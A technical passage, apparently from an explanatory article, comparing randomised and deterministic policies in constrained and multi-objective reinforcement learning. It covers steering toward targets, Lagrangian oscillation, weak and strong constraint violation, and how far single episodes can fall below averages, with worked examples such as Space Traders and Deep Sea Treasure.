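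A stationary deterministic policy averages (1, 0), (0, 1) or, if it moves at every step, (0, 0). A random policy that stays with probability p in both places spends half its time in each and averages (p/2, p/2). This approaches (1/2, 1/2) as p approaches 1, but at p = 1 the agent never leaves the east and averages (1, 0). No other stationary policy averages (1/2, 1/2) either, because an agent that keeps moving back and forth spends a fixed share of its time on moves that earn no reward, and an agent that stops moving earns only one kind of reward from then on.

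A deterministic policy can achieve a long-run average of exactly (1/2, 1/2) on every run by making its stays steadily longer. It stays for one step in the east, two in the west, three in the east, and so on. After 100 stays, it has earned 2,500 rewards in the east and 2,550 in the west and made 99 moves, for an average of (0.486, 0.495). The share of time spent moving tends to zero, and both averages tend to 1/2. This fails if the stays grow too quickly. If each is twice as long as the last, each makes up about half of the run by the time it ends, and both averages keep swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

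This policy needs unlimited memory because it counts ever longer stays. With finite memory, the agent could make every stay nine steps long, which averages (0.45, 0.45). The random policy with p = 0.9 has the same average and needs no memory. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) gives a general way to replace finite memory with randomness. It takes the loop that the deterministic policy eventually repeats and gives each action a probability equal to its frequency in that loop, which here means nine stays to one move. *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2016) proves that when the aim is to keep several long-run averages above given limits, some stationary random policy is as likely to succeed as any policy with finite memory. A stationary random policy can be certain to succeed even when every stationary deterministic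 policy is certain to fail.

The agent could also toss a coin at the start and then stay in one place for ever. Its expected average is (1/2, 1/2), but on each run it earns only one kind of reward. In the discounted case, by contrast, some stationary random policy always matches a mixture's expected return. Luo and Pappas's theorem about average costs does not apply here because it assumes that each stationary policy settles into the same states wherever it starts, whereas an agent that always stays put remains in its starting state.

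### Past events as a coin

Switching actions according to the time step works only if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly in an episode. If it faces the choice only once per episode, it can still vary its action between episodes by basing it on an earlier random event.

Roijers and colleagues' example of the agent with a memory works this way. The agent arrives with (5, 0) or (3, 3), equally likely, and then chooses between (4, 4) and (0, 5), with the smaller of the two returns as its utility. The table adds a third rule to the two compared earlier. It reverses the choices of the agent with a memory, which makes every episode less balanced:

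| Rule | Possible returns | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) after (5, 0), (4, 4) after (3, 3) | (5, 5), (7, 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Fair coin | (5, 5), (9, 4), (7, 7), (3, 8) | 6 | 4.75 |
| (4, 4) after (5, 0), (0, 5) after (3, 3) | (9, 4), (3, 8) | 6 | 3.5 |

All three rules have an expected return of (6, 6). Under SER, only the overall probability of each action matters, so the history can replace a coin flip, and it makes no difference which outcome leads to which action.

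A deterministic policy can use past events in place of random choices in any Markov decision process because, given the current state and action, the past does not affect what happens next. If a past event has probability p among the agent's visits to a state, then taking action A there only after that event gives the same expected return as taking A with probability p. The agent can only match probabilities available from its history. With one event of probability 0.3, it can take A with probability 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. With ten independent events of probability 1/2, it can use any multiple of 1/1,024 from 0 to 1.

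Some problems have no suitable event for a deterministic policy to base its choice on. The best mixture in Space Traders randomises the outbound route, but that choice comes before anything has happened. A deterministic policy for single missions therefore cannot reproduce the mixture, although an operator who runs many missions could switch routes between them.

The atomless processes mentioned earlier, in which no single state ever has a positive probability, are at the other extreme. Suppose the state in a one-step problem is a measurement x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The rule "take A if x is below 0.5, and B otherwise" is stationary and deterministic, and its expected return is (1.5, 1.5), the same as the coin's. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* credits Dvoretzky and colleagues with the first general result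 of this kind, for one-step problems. Their proof used Lyapunov's theorem that the possible values of an atomless vector measure form a convex set.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy had already shown that deterministic policies suffice in atomless processes with many steps if the action may depend on the time. Their 2018 theorem shows that, for discounted rewards, the action need not depend on the time. To prove it, they show that any deterministic policy's occupancy measure can be changed continuously into any other's, with every measure along the way also belonging to a deterministic policy. With one objective, the expected returns therefore form an interval, which is convex. The proof then adds objectives one at a time.

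These policies are formally deterministic, but their returns can vary as much as those of random policies. If the process draws a new x at every step, the rule above acts like a coin toss at every step. If it draws x once and keeps it (such a process is not atomless), the same rule acts like a mixture, choosing A throughout half the episodes and B throughout the others. The reasons for banning randomness may apply to these policies too. Someone who objects to choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss would probably also object to choosing it by the last decimal place of the patient's temperature.

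### Finding a good deterministic policy

Banning randomness also makes planning harder. When expected costs are limited, linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, credits Feinberg (2000) with proving that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with a single limit. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows polynomially with its size.

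The difficulty is that the agent must take each option entirely or not at all. Suppose the agent arrives at one of three sites, each with probability 1/3. At the first site, digging gives a reward of 30 at a cost of 18. At each of the other two, digging gives a reward of 21 at a cost of 15. The agent can also pass, for no reward and no cost. The expected cost must not exceed 10.

Digging at the first site adds 10 to the expected reward and 6 to the expected cost, and digging at either of the other two adds 7 and 5. The best random policy always digs at the first site, which has the best ratio of reward to cost, and digs at the second 80% of the time, which uses the remaining 4 of the cost limit. Its expected reward is 15.6. A deterministic agent can't dig at the first site and another, because the expected cost would be 11, above the limit of 10. Its best policy is to dig at the second and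 third sites, for an expected reward of 14. With many sites, finding the best deterministic policy is the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack under a weight limit, which is NP-hard.

McMahan reports that Dolgov and Durfee (2005) computed stationary deterministic policies exactly by mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can force the agent to use only one action in each state, but solving the programme can take exponential time. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) proves that, even with two objectives, deciding whether a stationary deterministic policy can achieve a given pair of values is NP-complete. It also uses mixed-integer programming to compute the Pareto-optimal trade-offs for 13 benchmark problems.

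McMahan's algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time when there is one limit. It adds a demand to each state, the expected reward the agent must still collect. The agent chooses an action together with a new demand for each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least the current demand. The algorithm finds the choice with the lowest cost that meets this condition.

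In the example with three sites, a demand of 14 can split into demands of 0, 21 and 21, at an expected cost of 10. The next higher achievable demand is 17, which splits into 30, 21 and 0 and costs 11, so the answer is 14. The demand serves as a memory, so the policy can take different actions in the same state depending on what has happened before.

Rounding the demands keeps their number manageable. With H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of size up to r, the algorithm finds a policy that stays within the limit and comes within ε of the best deterministic policy, in time of order H⁷S⁵Ar³/ε³. The time is polynomial but grows steeply. With only 10 steps and 10 states, H⁷S⁵ is 10¹².

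With two or more limits, even finding a deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) therefore lets the policy exceed each limit by up to ε. The agent divides up the remaining cost budget instead of the demanded reward. For any fixed number of limits, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a policy whose expected reward is at least that of the best deterministic policy that stays within every limit.

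These algorithms need to know the transition probabilities. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead trains a random policy from experience and switches off the randomness after training. The method performed well on simulated control tasks, but switching off the randomness can violate the limits in a problem that needs randomness to meet them. In Space Traders, for example, keeping only the more likely policy of the best mixture leaves TI, which misses the 88% requirement.

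## What happens when the policy changes from one episode to the next?

An operator who runs many missions can use one deterministic policy within each mission and change it between missions. If only the average over all missions matters, this switching can replace drawing a policy at random from a mixture. Some agents switch deliberately to bring the average return to a chosen target, while others switch because their learning rule repeatedly overshoots a limit and corrects.

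### Steering towards a target

Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test problem on a grid. A submarine sets out from the shore and travels to one of ten treasures on the seabed, where the more valuable ones lie further away. The return lists minus the number of steps first and the value of the treasure second. Nothing in the problem is random, and the ten Pareto-optimal deterministic policies return

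(−1, 1), (−3, 2), (−5, 3), (−7, 5), (−8, 8), (−9, 16), (−13, 24), (−14, 50), (−17, 74) and (−19, 124).

Vamplew and colleagues consider an agent that alternates between going to the nearest treasure and going to the furthest one. Its average return is (−10, 62.5), which dominates two of the other policies, (−13, 24) and (−14, 50). Each of the remaining six is dominated by some other mix of the nearest-treasure and furthest-treasure policies. For example, an agent whose mix averages 9 steps per episode collects 55.7 on average, while the best deterministic policy with 9 steps collects 16.

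Steering lets the agent reach the right proportion without calculating it. Before each episode, the agent compares its average treasure so far with a target. If the average is below the target, it follows the policy worth (−19, 124), and otherwise the one worth (−1, 1). With a target of 50, and counting the empty record at the start as below target, the agent goes to the far treasure in episodes 1, 4, 7 and 9 of the first ten, averaging 50.2 in treasure and 8.2 steps per episode. In the long run, it averages 50 in treasure and 8.17 steps, while the fastest deterministic policy that collects at least 50 takes 14 steps.

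Two policies are enough here because they are the only corners of the upper boundary. Steering only sets how often the agent uses each policy, so, as with a mixture, someone still has to choose policies whose mixtures lie on that boundary.

Episodes of Deep Sea Treasure return treasure values of either 124 or 1, and about 60% return 1, so no single episode comes near the target of 50. Vamplew and colleagues therefore recommend steering for SER but not for ESR, and they note that even a user who cares about SER may want to limit the variation between episodes.

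### How quickly the average settles

Switching by a fixed rule brings the average to its target faster than drawing at random. If the agent alternates between the two treasures, starting with the far one, its average treasure is exactly 62.5 after an even number of episodes and too high by 61.5/N after an odd number N. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode instead, the average has a standard deviation of 61.5/√N. With alternation, the average stays within 1 of the target from the 62nd episode on, whereas with the coin it takes about 3,800 episodes for the standard deviation to fall to 1.

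The steering rule has the same 1/N rate. Let D be the total treasure so far minus 50 for every episode played. D rises by 74 when the average is below 50 and falls by 49 otherwise, so it stays between −49 and 74. After N episodes, the average is therefore within 74/N of 50.

Steering can also correct for bad luck, which a fixed schedule cannot do. Suppose an operator in Space Traders flies TI whenever the success rate so far is at least 88%, and II otherwise. The success rate can fall below 88% only when a TI mission fails, and the operator then flies II, which never fails, until the rate recovers. After N missions, the number of successes is never more than 0.88 below 0.88N, so the first 100 missions always include at least 88 successes. If the operator instead draws TI or II at random before each mission, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the chance of fewer than 88 successes in the first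 100 missions is about 42%.

Chance then affects the average time instead, because an unlucky operator has to fly the slow route more often. The promise also applies only to the whole record, and any mission under TI still has a 15% chance of failing.

### Steering with many objectives

With one target number, the agent only has to know whether its average is too high or too low. With several objectives, it can miss the target in many directions. Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to choose a policy for each direction, an idea they had set out more briefly in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. The user specifies a target set of acceptable average reward vectors. For a task with episodes, the method works as follows:

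1. Before each episode, find the point of the target set that is closest to the average return so far.
2. Use the direction from the average to that point as weights for the objectives.
3. Follow a policy that is best for this weighted sum until the episode ends.

If the average is already in the target set, the agent may follow any policy.

The options are again A (3, 0), B (0, 3) and C (1, 1), and the average must be at least 1.4 on both objectives. An agent that starts with C will next choose A, B, A and B, reaching the target after five episodes. This is the same sequence as in the Frank–Wolfe example, but the weights differ. After C and A, the average is (2, 0.5), and the only objective still too low is the second, which gets all the weight. The agent also plays each policy as it chooses it, while the Frank–Wolfe learner built a list to use later.

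The method works whenever the target set is convex and contains an achievable return. Because the set is convex, all of it, including the achievable return, lies on or beyond the line through the closest target point at right angles to the steering direction. The policy with the best weighted score scores at least as high as that return, so its expected return also lies on or beyond the line.

Let dₙ be the distance from the average to the target set after n episodes, and let B bound the distance between one episode's return and the closest target point. On average over the randomness in the next episode,

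(n + 1)²dₙ₊₁² ≤ n²dₙ² + B².

Adding up these steps gives a typical distance of at most B/√n after n episodes. This general bound is no better than the rate for coin tosses. The distance shrinks faster in Deep Sea Treasure because the returns there are not random and the agent corrects only one number.

### Why steer if a random policy would do?

Mannor and Shimkin point out that in an ordinary Markov decision process, any average that steering can reach can also be reached by some stationary policy, possibly a random one. They say this under an assumption about revisiting states that they make throughout their theory. They are mainly interested in a harder setting, where other agents or the weather also affect the rewards and may behave in any way.

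They illustrate this with a heater and a cooler. In each period, the agent runs one of them. The cooler brings the temperature to between 10 and 15 degrees and the heater to between 25 and 30, with the exact value depending on the weather. The user wants a long-run average between 19 and 21. If the agent heats a fixed share p of the time, the average can be anywhere from 10 + 15p to 15 + 15p. That range is five degrees wide, so no fixed share guarantees an average within the user's two-degree range. An agent that cools when its average so far is above 21 and heats when it is below 19 reaches the target whatever the weather.

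The temperature itself is not between 19 and 21 in any period. A user who cares about each period could add an objective that counts the periods outside the range, and Mannor and Shimkin suggest steering the average count per period to zero. With this heater and cooler the average would always be 1, which would at least show that the equipment cannot keep the temperature in range.

The theory behind steering goes back to David Blackwell's 1956 work on repeated games with vector payoffs. Blackwell called a set approachable if a player can make the average payoff converge to it against every opponent. If the set is convex, the player can do this exactly when a suitable policy exists for every steering direction. Later work extended the theorem to processes with states, and Mannor and Shimkin added learning for agents that don't know the rewards or transition probabilities.

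They assume that the agent keeps returning to some reference state, whatever anyone does, and let it change policy only there. In a task with episodes, the reference state is a fixed starting state. The assumption fails in the earlier example with two places, east and west, because an agent that decides to stay in the west never returns to the east.

The agent also cannot learn a policy for every steering direction, because there are infinitely many. Mannor and Shimkin prove that a finite grid of directions is enough to get within any chosen distance ε of the target set, although the number of directions in their bound grows as (1/ε)ᵏ for k objectives. One of their algorithms runs a separate single-reward learner for each direction on the grid. Another works on one direction at a time and starts a new learner when the direction changes.

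The grid can be much coarser in practice. In a simulated greenhouse with targets for temperature and humidity, nine directions were enough to bring the average to the edge of the target set and keep it there, even though the weather was simulated to work against the agent. In another test, the agent managed a queue with room for nine messages, choosing between a slow and a fast service rate while keeping the average rate under a limit. With ten directions, the estimated best reward settled at 4.02, 3.92 and 3.45 for limits of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55.

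Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) developed two further algorithms, w-steering and Q-steering, in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*. Because w-steering adapts the earlier method directly, it needs to know which states are recurrent, meaning that the agent is sure to revisit them. Q-steering does not need this information. Both algorithms clearly outperformed stationary deterministic policies. Both performed well when they knew the recurrent states, but Q-steering was significantly better than w-steering when they did not.

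Q-steering also lets a person change the target while the agent is learning, using a picture of the available trade-offs. Vamplew and colleagues demonstrated the method by controlling a home battery charged by solar panels. This problem has too many states to list their values in a table, so the agent has to approximate them.

### When learning itself causes the switching

Learners that have to respect a limit often switch between policies without anyone having planned it. The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price on the limited quantity. In Space Traders, the price is λ, the worth of a successful mission in units of time. The learner repeats two steps:

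1. Find the policy with the highest value of λ × success rate + time score.
2. Change the price to max(0, λ + η(0.88 − success rate)), where η is the step size.

If the policy succeeds too rarely, the price of success rises. If it succeeds more often than necessary, the price falls. Suppose that the learner knows every policy's expected return exactly, that η is 10 and that the price starts at 0. For 43 episodes, TT is best and the price climbs quickly. TI is then best for 75 episodes, and the price climbs slowly because TI misses the requirement by only 0.03. In episode 119, the price is above 90 for the first time, and from then on the same five episodes repeat forever:

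| Episode | Price | Best policy | Success rate | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 90.2 | II | 1 | −1.2 |
| 120 | 89.0 | TI | 0.85 | +0.3 |
| 121 | 89.3 | TI | 0.85 | +0.3 |
| 122 | 89.6 | TI | 0.85 | +0.3 |
| 123 | 89.9 | TI | 0.85 | +0.3 |

The agent uses TI in 80% of the episodes and II in the other 20%, as in the best mixture, so the average over each cycle is optimal. But TI breaks the requirement, and II takes almost twice as long as necessary.

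A smaller step size does not end the cycle. With η = 1, the price moves by 0.03 and 0.12 instead of 0.3 and 1.2, but the learner still ends up using TI four times as often as II. The best policy falls short of 88% when the price is below 90 and exceeds it when the price is above 90. At 90, the two policies tie, so the price alone doesn't determine how often to use each.

Many practical algorithms are "primal-dual", which means they improve the policy only a little in each round instead of solving the whole problem. Their policies can swing back and forth too. In simulations reported in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), a larger learning rate made the policies of a standard primal-dual method swing faster but did not change the size of the swings.

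### What the classical proofs cover

The usual guarantee follows from the price rule itself. Each episode raises the price by at least η times the amount by which that episode's policy misses the requirement. (A policy that exceeds the requirement counts as a negative miss.) After K episodes, therefore,

sum of the misses ≤ (final price − starting price)/η.

If the price stays bounded, the right-hand side doesn't grow with K, so the average miss shrinks to zero as K grows. In the example, the price never exceeds 90.3, so the misses add up to at most 9.03, and the average over 1,000 episodes is at most 0.009. The inequality limits only the sum of the misses, in which one episode with II cancels four with TI, so it doesn't limit how far any single policy misses.

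A similar argument for the reward shows that a mixture drawing uniformly from all the policies used so far is close to optimal. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, object that such a mixture is nearly optimal only when averaged over many episodes and may be far from optimal in each one. They make this point about earlier model-free algorithms, which learn values without estimating the transition probabilities.

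### Weak and strong violation

Researchers measure a learner's record on a limit in two ways. Let mₖ be the amount by which the expected return of the policy in episode k misses the limit, with a negative value if the policy has room to spare. The weak violation adds first and then cuts off at zero:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K).

The strong violation cuts off in each episode and then adds:

max(0, m₁) + max(0, m₂) + … + max(0, m_K).

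Some definitions of the weak version leave out the cut-off, so a cautious learner can score below zero. The table compares the two measures over 1,000 episodes. The last three rows refer to the 88% requirement in Space Traders.

| Policies used | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|
| Alternately missing by 1 and exceeding by 1 | 0 | 500 |
| TI four times, then II, repeatedly | 0 | 24 |
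| DI every time | 0 | 0 |
| A random policy that picks TI's route out with probability 0.8 and II's with 0.2, every time | 0 | 0 |

The same distinction applies to the reward. Weak regret adds up how far each policy's expected reward falls short of the best allowed policy's. A policy that breaks the limit can exceed that reward and so cancel earlier shortfalls. In the Space Traders cycle, TI is 2.7 units faster than the best allowed average of 11.2 and II is 10.8 slower, so the weak regret over five episodes is zero. Strong regret counts only the shortfalls, which total 10.8.

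If the strong violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, then the share of episodes whose policy misses the limit by ε or more shrinks towards zero, for any fixed ε > 0. A total strong violation of V allows at most V/ε such episodes, so if V grows like √K, the bound on their share falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in K. A weak violation of zero, by contrast, allows half of all policies to miss the limit by a wide margin forever.

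### Removing the cancellation

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta asked in 2020 whether Lagrangian methods could keep strong violation growing only slowly. Their linear programming algorithm already did this. It has no Lagrange multiplier to overshoot, but solving a linear programme in every episode is slow in large problems.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a first positive answer by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, so that the policy responds gradually to the Lagrange multiplier. In Space Traders, suppose the multiplier is 89 and η is 100. Without the penalty, the learner would choose TI. With it, the best response is to fly TI with probability 0.867 and II otherwise, which succeeds 87% of the time. The multiplier then rises by η times the violation, 100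 × 0.01, to exactly 90, and the best response becomes the 80:20 mixture. The multiplier then stops changing, and every later episode uses the same policy.

The penalised problem no longer has a single reward, so the algorithm solves it by Frank–Wolfe steps. The algorithm achieves strong regret and strong violation of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. The user has to supply a safe policy that meets every limit with some margin, and a lower bound on that margin. In the paper's example of a racing car, such a policy may drive very slowly but stays well inside the track. The learner plays the safe policy for an initial period, whose length in the bound can quadruple if the margin halves.

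The 2024 method by Müller and colleagues requires that a safe policy exist, but the learner doesn't need to start with one. The method's theoretical settings do depend on that policy's safety margin. Like the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, it adds an entropy bonus, and it also pulls the Lagrange multiplier slightly towards zero in every round. The learner can then settle on a random policy instead of jumping between deterministic ones. In theory, the bonus should be smaller when there are more episodes.

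They prove that the last policy, not just the average of all the policies, converges to an optimal one. This was the first such proof for a primal-dual method with any number of limits. The guaranteed rate is slow. Strong violation grows at most like K^0.93, so reducing the bound on the average violation per episode by a factor of ten takes roughly 10¹⁴ times as many episodes.

The simulations were more encouraging. Müller and colleagues generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made its one limit conflict with the reward. The standard method kept breaking the limit for as long as they ran it, while the new method's swings died down. The standard method did better on the weak measures, so anyone comparing the two on those alone would have chosen the method that stays unsafe. They tuned both methods by trial and report the best of six settings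 for each. With the settings from the theory, the new method would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

Later in 2024, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, by Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, gave an efficient primal-dual method that achieves the best possible rate, √K. Its Lagrange multiplier is zero when the current policy seems to meet the limit, and a fixed maximum of (L + 1)/ρ when the policy seems to break it. Here L is the number of steps per episode and ρ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit. The user must know ρ.

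The jumping penalty rate helps because its maximum is high enough that no policy gains by breaking the limit. In Space Traders with a maximum rate of 200, TI breaks the limit by 0.03, so the penalty lowers its time score from −8.5 to −14.5. II incurs no penalty and scores −22. The 80:20 mixture scores −11.2, and no policy does better. Under this rule, each policy's penalised score is at most that of the best allowed policy, apart from estimation errors that fade as data accumulate. No episode can then offset another's shortfall, so a bound on the sum of the shortfalls also bounds the strong regret.

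The policy changes gradually, through a learning rule designed for rewards that may change in any way between episodes. In effect, the learner maximises the time score minus 200 times any shortfall in success, which is a concave utility of the expected return. This utility replaces the infinite drop at the threshold with a steep slope.

### Finding one policy, or hiding the swings

Zhou and colleagues find a single good policy in a different way. An optimal policy needs to randomise in only a few states, so their algorithm first removes actions that such a policy doesn't need, which shows where randomising is necessary. It then learns how often to use each of the remaining deterministic policies and merges them into one randomised policy.

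For problems that satisfy a separation condition, the regret grows like √K, while the best earlier model-free method had a bound of order K^(4/5). The final policy meets all the limits and is nearly optimal with high probability. However, the paper guarantees only zero weak violation during learning, so individual policies may break the limits.

The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) still swings between extreme policies, but only while planning. Before each episode, it runs many rounds of Lagrange multiplier and policy updates in a model estimated from past data. It then plays a mixture of the resulting policies in the environment, rather than each extreme in turn. The analysis of the learning phase again uses weak violation.

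The main results concern the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy that is within ε of the best reward and exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. This matches the lower bound for problems without a cost limit. Finding a policy that never exceeds the limit takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 100 times as many episodes when H = 10 and ζ = 1.

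### Strong violation still averages over outcomes

Papers on strong violation often use driving as their motivation. Müller and colleagues point out, as do Stradi and colleagues, that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for crashing into a wall. But strong violation depends on each policy's expected cost, not on what happens in each episode. If the limit is an expected 0.01 crashes per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred has a strong violation of zero, however many trips it makes, because its expected cost still averages the crash with the 99 safe trips.

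Over 1,000 missions in Space Traders, the cycle of TI and II has a strong violation of 24, while the random policy with the same proportions has 0, although both lose 120 missions on average. They differ only in whether the operator chooses the route out by a schedule or a random draw, and the draw is treated as part of a single policy when strong violation is calculated. DI also has a strong violation of 0 and loses 100 missions on average. A limit on the expected number of failures rules out failure in single episodes only if the limit is zero.

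## How far can a single episode fall below the average?

A Space Traders policy that meets the 88% requirement exactly still loses 12 missions in every hundred on average. The implications of such a requirement for the next mission depend on what it averages over, how much the returns vary and how many missions there will be.

### Three levels of guarantee

Suppose that an agent plays K episodes, possibly with a different policy in each, and that Gₖ is the return vector of episode k. A requirement, such as a minimum for each objective, can hold at three levels:

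- **Average:** the mean of E[G₁], …, E[G_K] meets the requirement.
- **Per-policy:** E[Gₖ] meets the requirement for every k.
- **Per-episode:** Gₖ itself meets the requirement in every episode.

If the acceptable returns form a convex set, a per-episode guarantee implies a per-policy guarantee, which implies an average guarantee. The reverse implications do not hold. In Space Traders, repeating a cycle of four TI missions and one II mission guarantees 88% success only on average, because TI alone succeeds 85% of the time. DI gives a per-policy guarantee, as does the random policy that chooses between TI and II afresh for each mission. Strong violation checks for the per-policy guarantee. Because a single mission either succeeds or fails, only II, which always succeeds, gives a per-episode guarantee.

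Steering keeps the average of the actual returns on target, but it too promises nothing about the next episode.

### What a limit on the mean allows

Markov's inequality limits how often a cost can be large. If a cost X is never negative and has mean m, then

P(X ≥ a) ≤ m/a.

If the mean cost is 1, at most 1% of episodes can cost 100 or more, since a larger share would by itself push the mean above 1. A policy that costs 100 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise reaches this limit. It has the same expected cost as a policy that costs exactly 1 every time.

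Such a policy can also look harmless for a long time. The chance that 100 episodes in a row have zero cost is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An observer needs to watch 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the large cost at least once.

For returns, the corresponding limit depends on the largest possible return M. If the mean is m, the chance of a return of b or less is at most (M − m)/(M − b). In Deep Sea Treasure, the largest treasure is worth 124, so an agent that averages 50 can collect the treasure worth 1 in at most 74/123, or about 60%, of episodes. The steering agent described earlier reaches this limit exactly. If returns have no upper limit, the mean alone gives no such limit, because one extremely good episode can offset any number of bad ones.

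Knowing the standard deviation σ as well gives a limit that works in both cases. By the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality,

P(G ≤ m − t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

In the 100-step example, A gives a reward of (3, 0), B gives (0, 3), and the mean of each objective is 150. Tossing a coin at every step to choose between them gives a standard deviation of 15, so by Cantelli's inequality the chance that the first objective falls 50 or more below its mean is at most 8.3%. The actual chance is about 0.04%. Tossing the coin once per episode gives a standard deviation of 150. The chance of a fall of 150 or more is then at most 50% by the same inequality, and the actual chance is also 50%.

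### How many episodes does an average need?

The average of n independent returns has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For it to be within t of the expected return with 95% confidence, the agent needs about

n = (1.96σ/t)²

episodes. If a fair coin sends the submarine to a treasure worth 1 or 124, σ is 61.5, and about 580 episodes bring the average within 5 of 62.5. Getting within 1 takes 25 times as many, or about 14,500. An operator who knows only that treasures are worth between 1 and 124 can use Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about their distribution and asks for about 1,120 episodes to get within 5. Alternating between the two treasures keeps the average within 5 from the 12th episode on.

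Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives a daily commuter as an example of someone who should care about averages. If travel times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the commuter makes 230 independent trips a year, the year's average is within about 1.3 minutes of the expected time, with 95% confidence. If bad days come in runs, for example because of roadworks, it takes more trips for the average to get that close. Rodriguez-Soto's contrasting example is a patient who receives a treatment once, so there are no other outcomes to offset a bad one.

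### Four ways to reach the same mean

In the 100-step example, an agent can average (150, 150) in four ways. The table shows what happens if the user requires at least 100 on each objective.

| Method | First objective in one episode | Chance that an objective ends below 100 | Episodes until the average is within 5 | Level at which the requirement holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw all A or all B at the start | 0 or 300 | 100% | about 3,460 (95% confidence) | per-policy |
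| Toss a coin at every step | usually 120 to 180 | 0.09% | about 35 (95% confidence) | per-policy |
| Alternate A and B within the episode | 150 | 0 | 1 | per-episode |
| Alternate episodes of all A and all B | 0 or 300 | 100% | 30 | average |

The level of guarantee doesn't measure the risk in a single episode. The first two methods give the same level, but one breaks the requirement in every episode and the other in fewer than one in a thousand. Alternating episodes gives a weaker guarantee than the draw at the start. A single episode looks the same under both, with one objective ending at 0, but with alternation the operator knows in advance which one.

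Only switching within the episode gives a per-episode guarantee here, and it is unavailable if the agent chooses just once per episode.

### Scoring a known number of episodes

SER and ESR are the two ends of a scale. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study the cases in between, where a user cares about the combined result of n episodes, or "trials". Their utilities depend on the share of time that the agent spends in each state, but the same idea works for returns. The objective is then

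E[u((G₁ + … + Gₙ)/n)].

With n = 1 this is ESR, and as n grows it approaches SER. The three options (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) with utility √v₁ + √v₂ show how quickly the best choice can change:

| Episodes that count | Always C | A or B by a new coin toss each episode | A and B in alternate episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 2.45 |
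| No limit | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

C is best for a single episode, but the coin is already better over two. An agent that remembers its first choice does better still, because it can choose differently the second time.

In the 2022 paper, Jensen's inequality puts the infinite-trials score at or below the finite-trials score. This is correct for convex functions, such as a distance from an expert's behaviour that the agent should minimise. The inequality reverses for concave utilities, and *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the paper, gives it in that form. In both cases the infinite-trials score is optimistic.

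Both papers list linear constraints as a case where the number of trials makes no difference. Such constraints limit only the expected cost per episode, which doesn't depend on how many episodes are run. If every episode must stay within the limit, the number of trials does matter, as Space Traders shows.

Mutti and colleagues also limit how much an agent can lose by optimising for infinitely many trials when only n count. With S states, T steps per episode and a utility that changes at a rate of at most L, the loss is at most

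4LT√(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, which is of order LT√(S/n). The formula shows that the loss fades as n grows, but it is a poor guide to its size. With 10 states, 10 steps, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 462/√n. The loss can never exceed 2 in this case, because two sets of time shares differ by at most 2 in total. The formula therefore adds nothing until n exceeds about 53,000.

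An upper limit on the gap between the finite-trials and infinite-trials scores also leaves open whether the gap is greater than zero. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lower limit on the gap for discounted episodes that never end. If the cost function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the gap for a given policy is at least a constant times V/K, where K is the number of trials and V is the total variance of the time shares in a single trial.

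In their example, an agent leaves its starting state for one of two others and stays there forever. Its cost is the sum of the squared shares of discounted time it spends in each state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of choosing either state, the average shares are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, giving a cost of 0.415. But in a single trial the shares are 0.1 for the starting state, 0.9 for the chosen state and 0 for the other, giving a cost of 0.82. When the shares are averaged over K trials, the expected cost is 0.415 + 0.405/K, so the lower limit is exact in this example.

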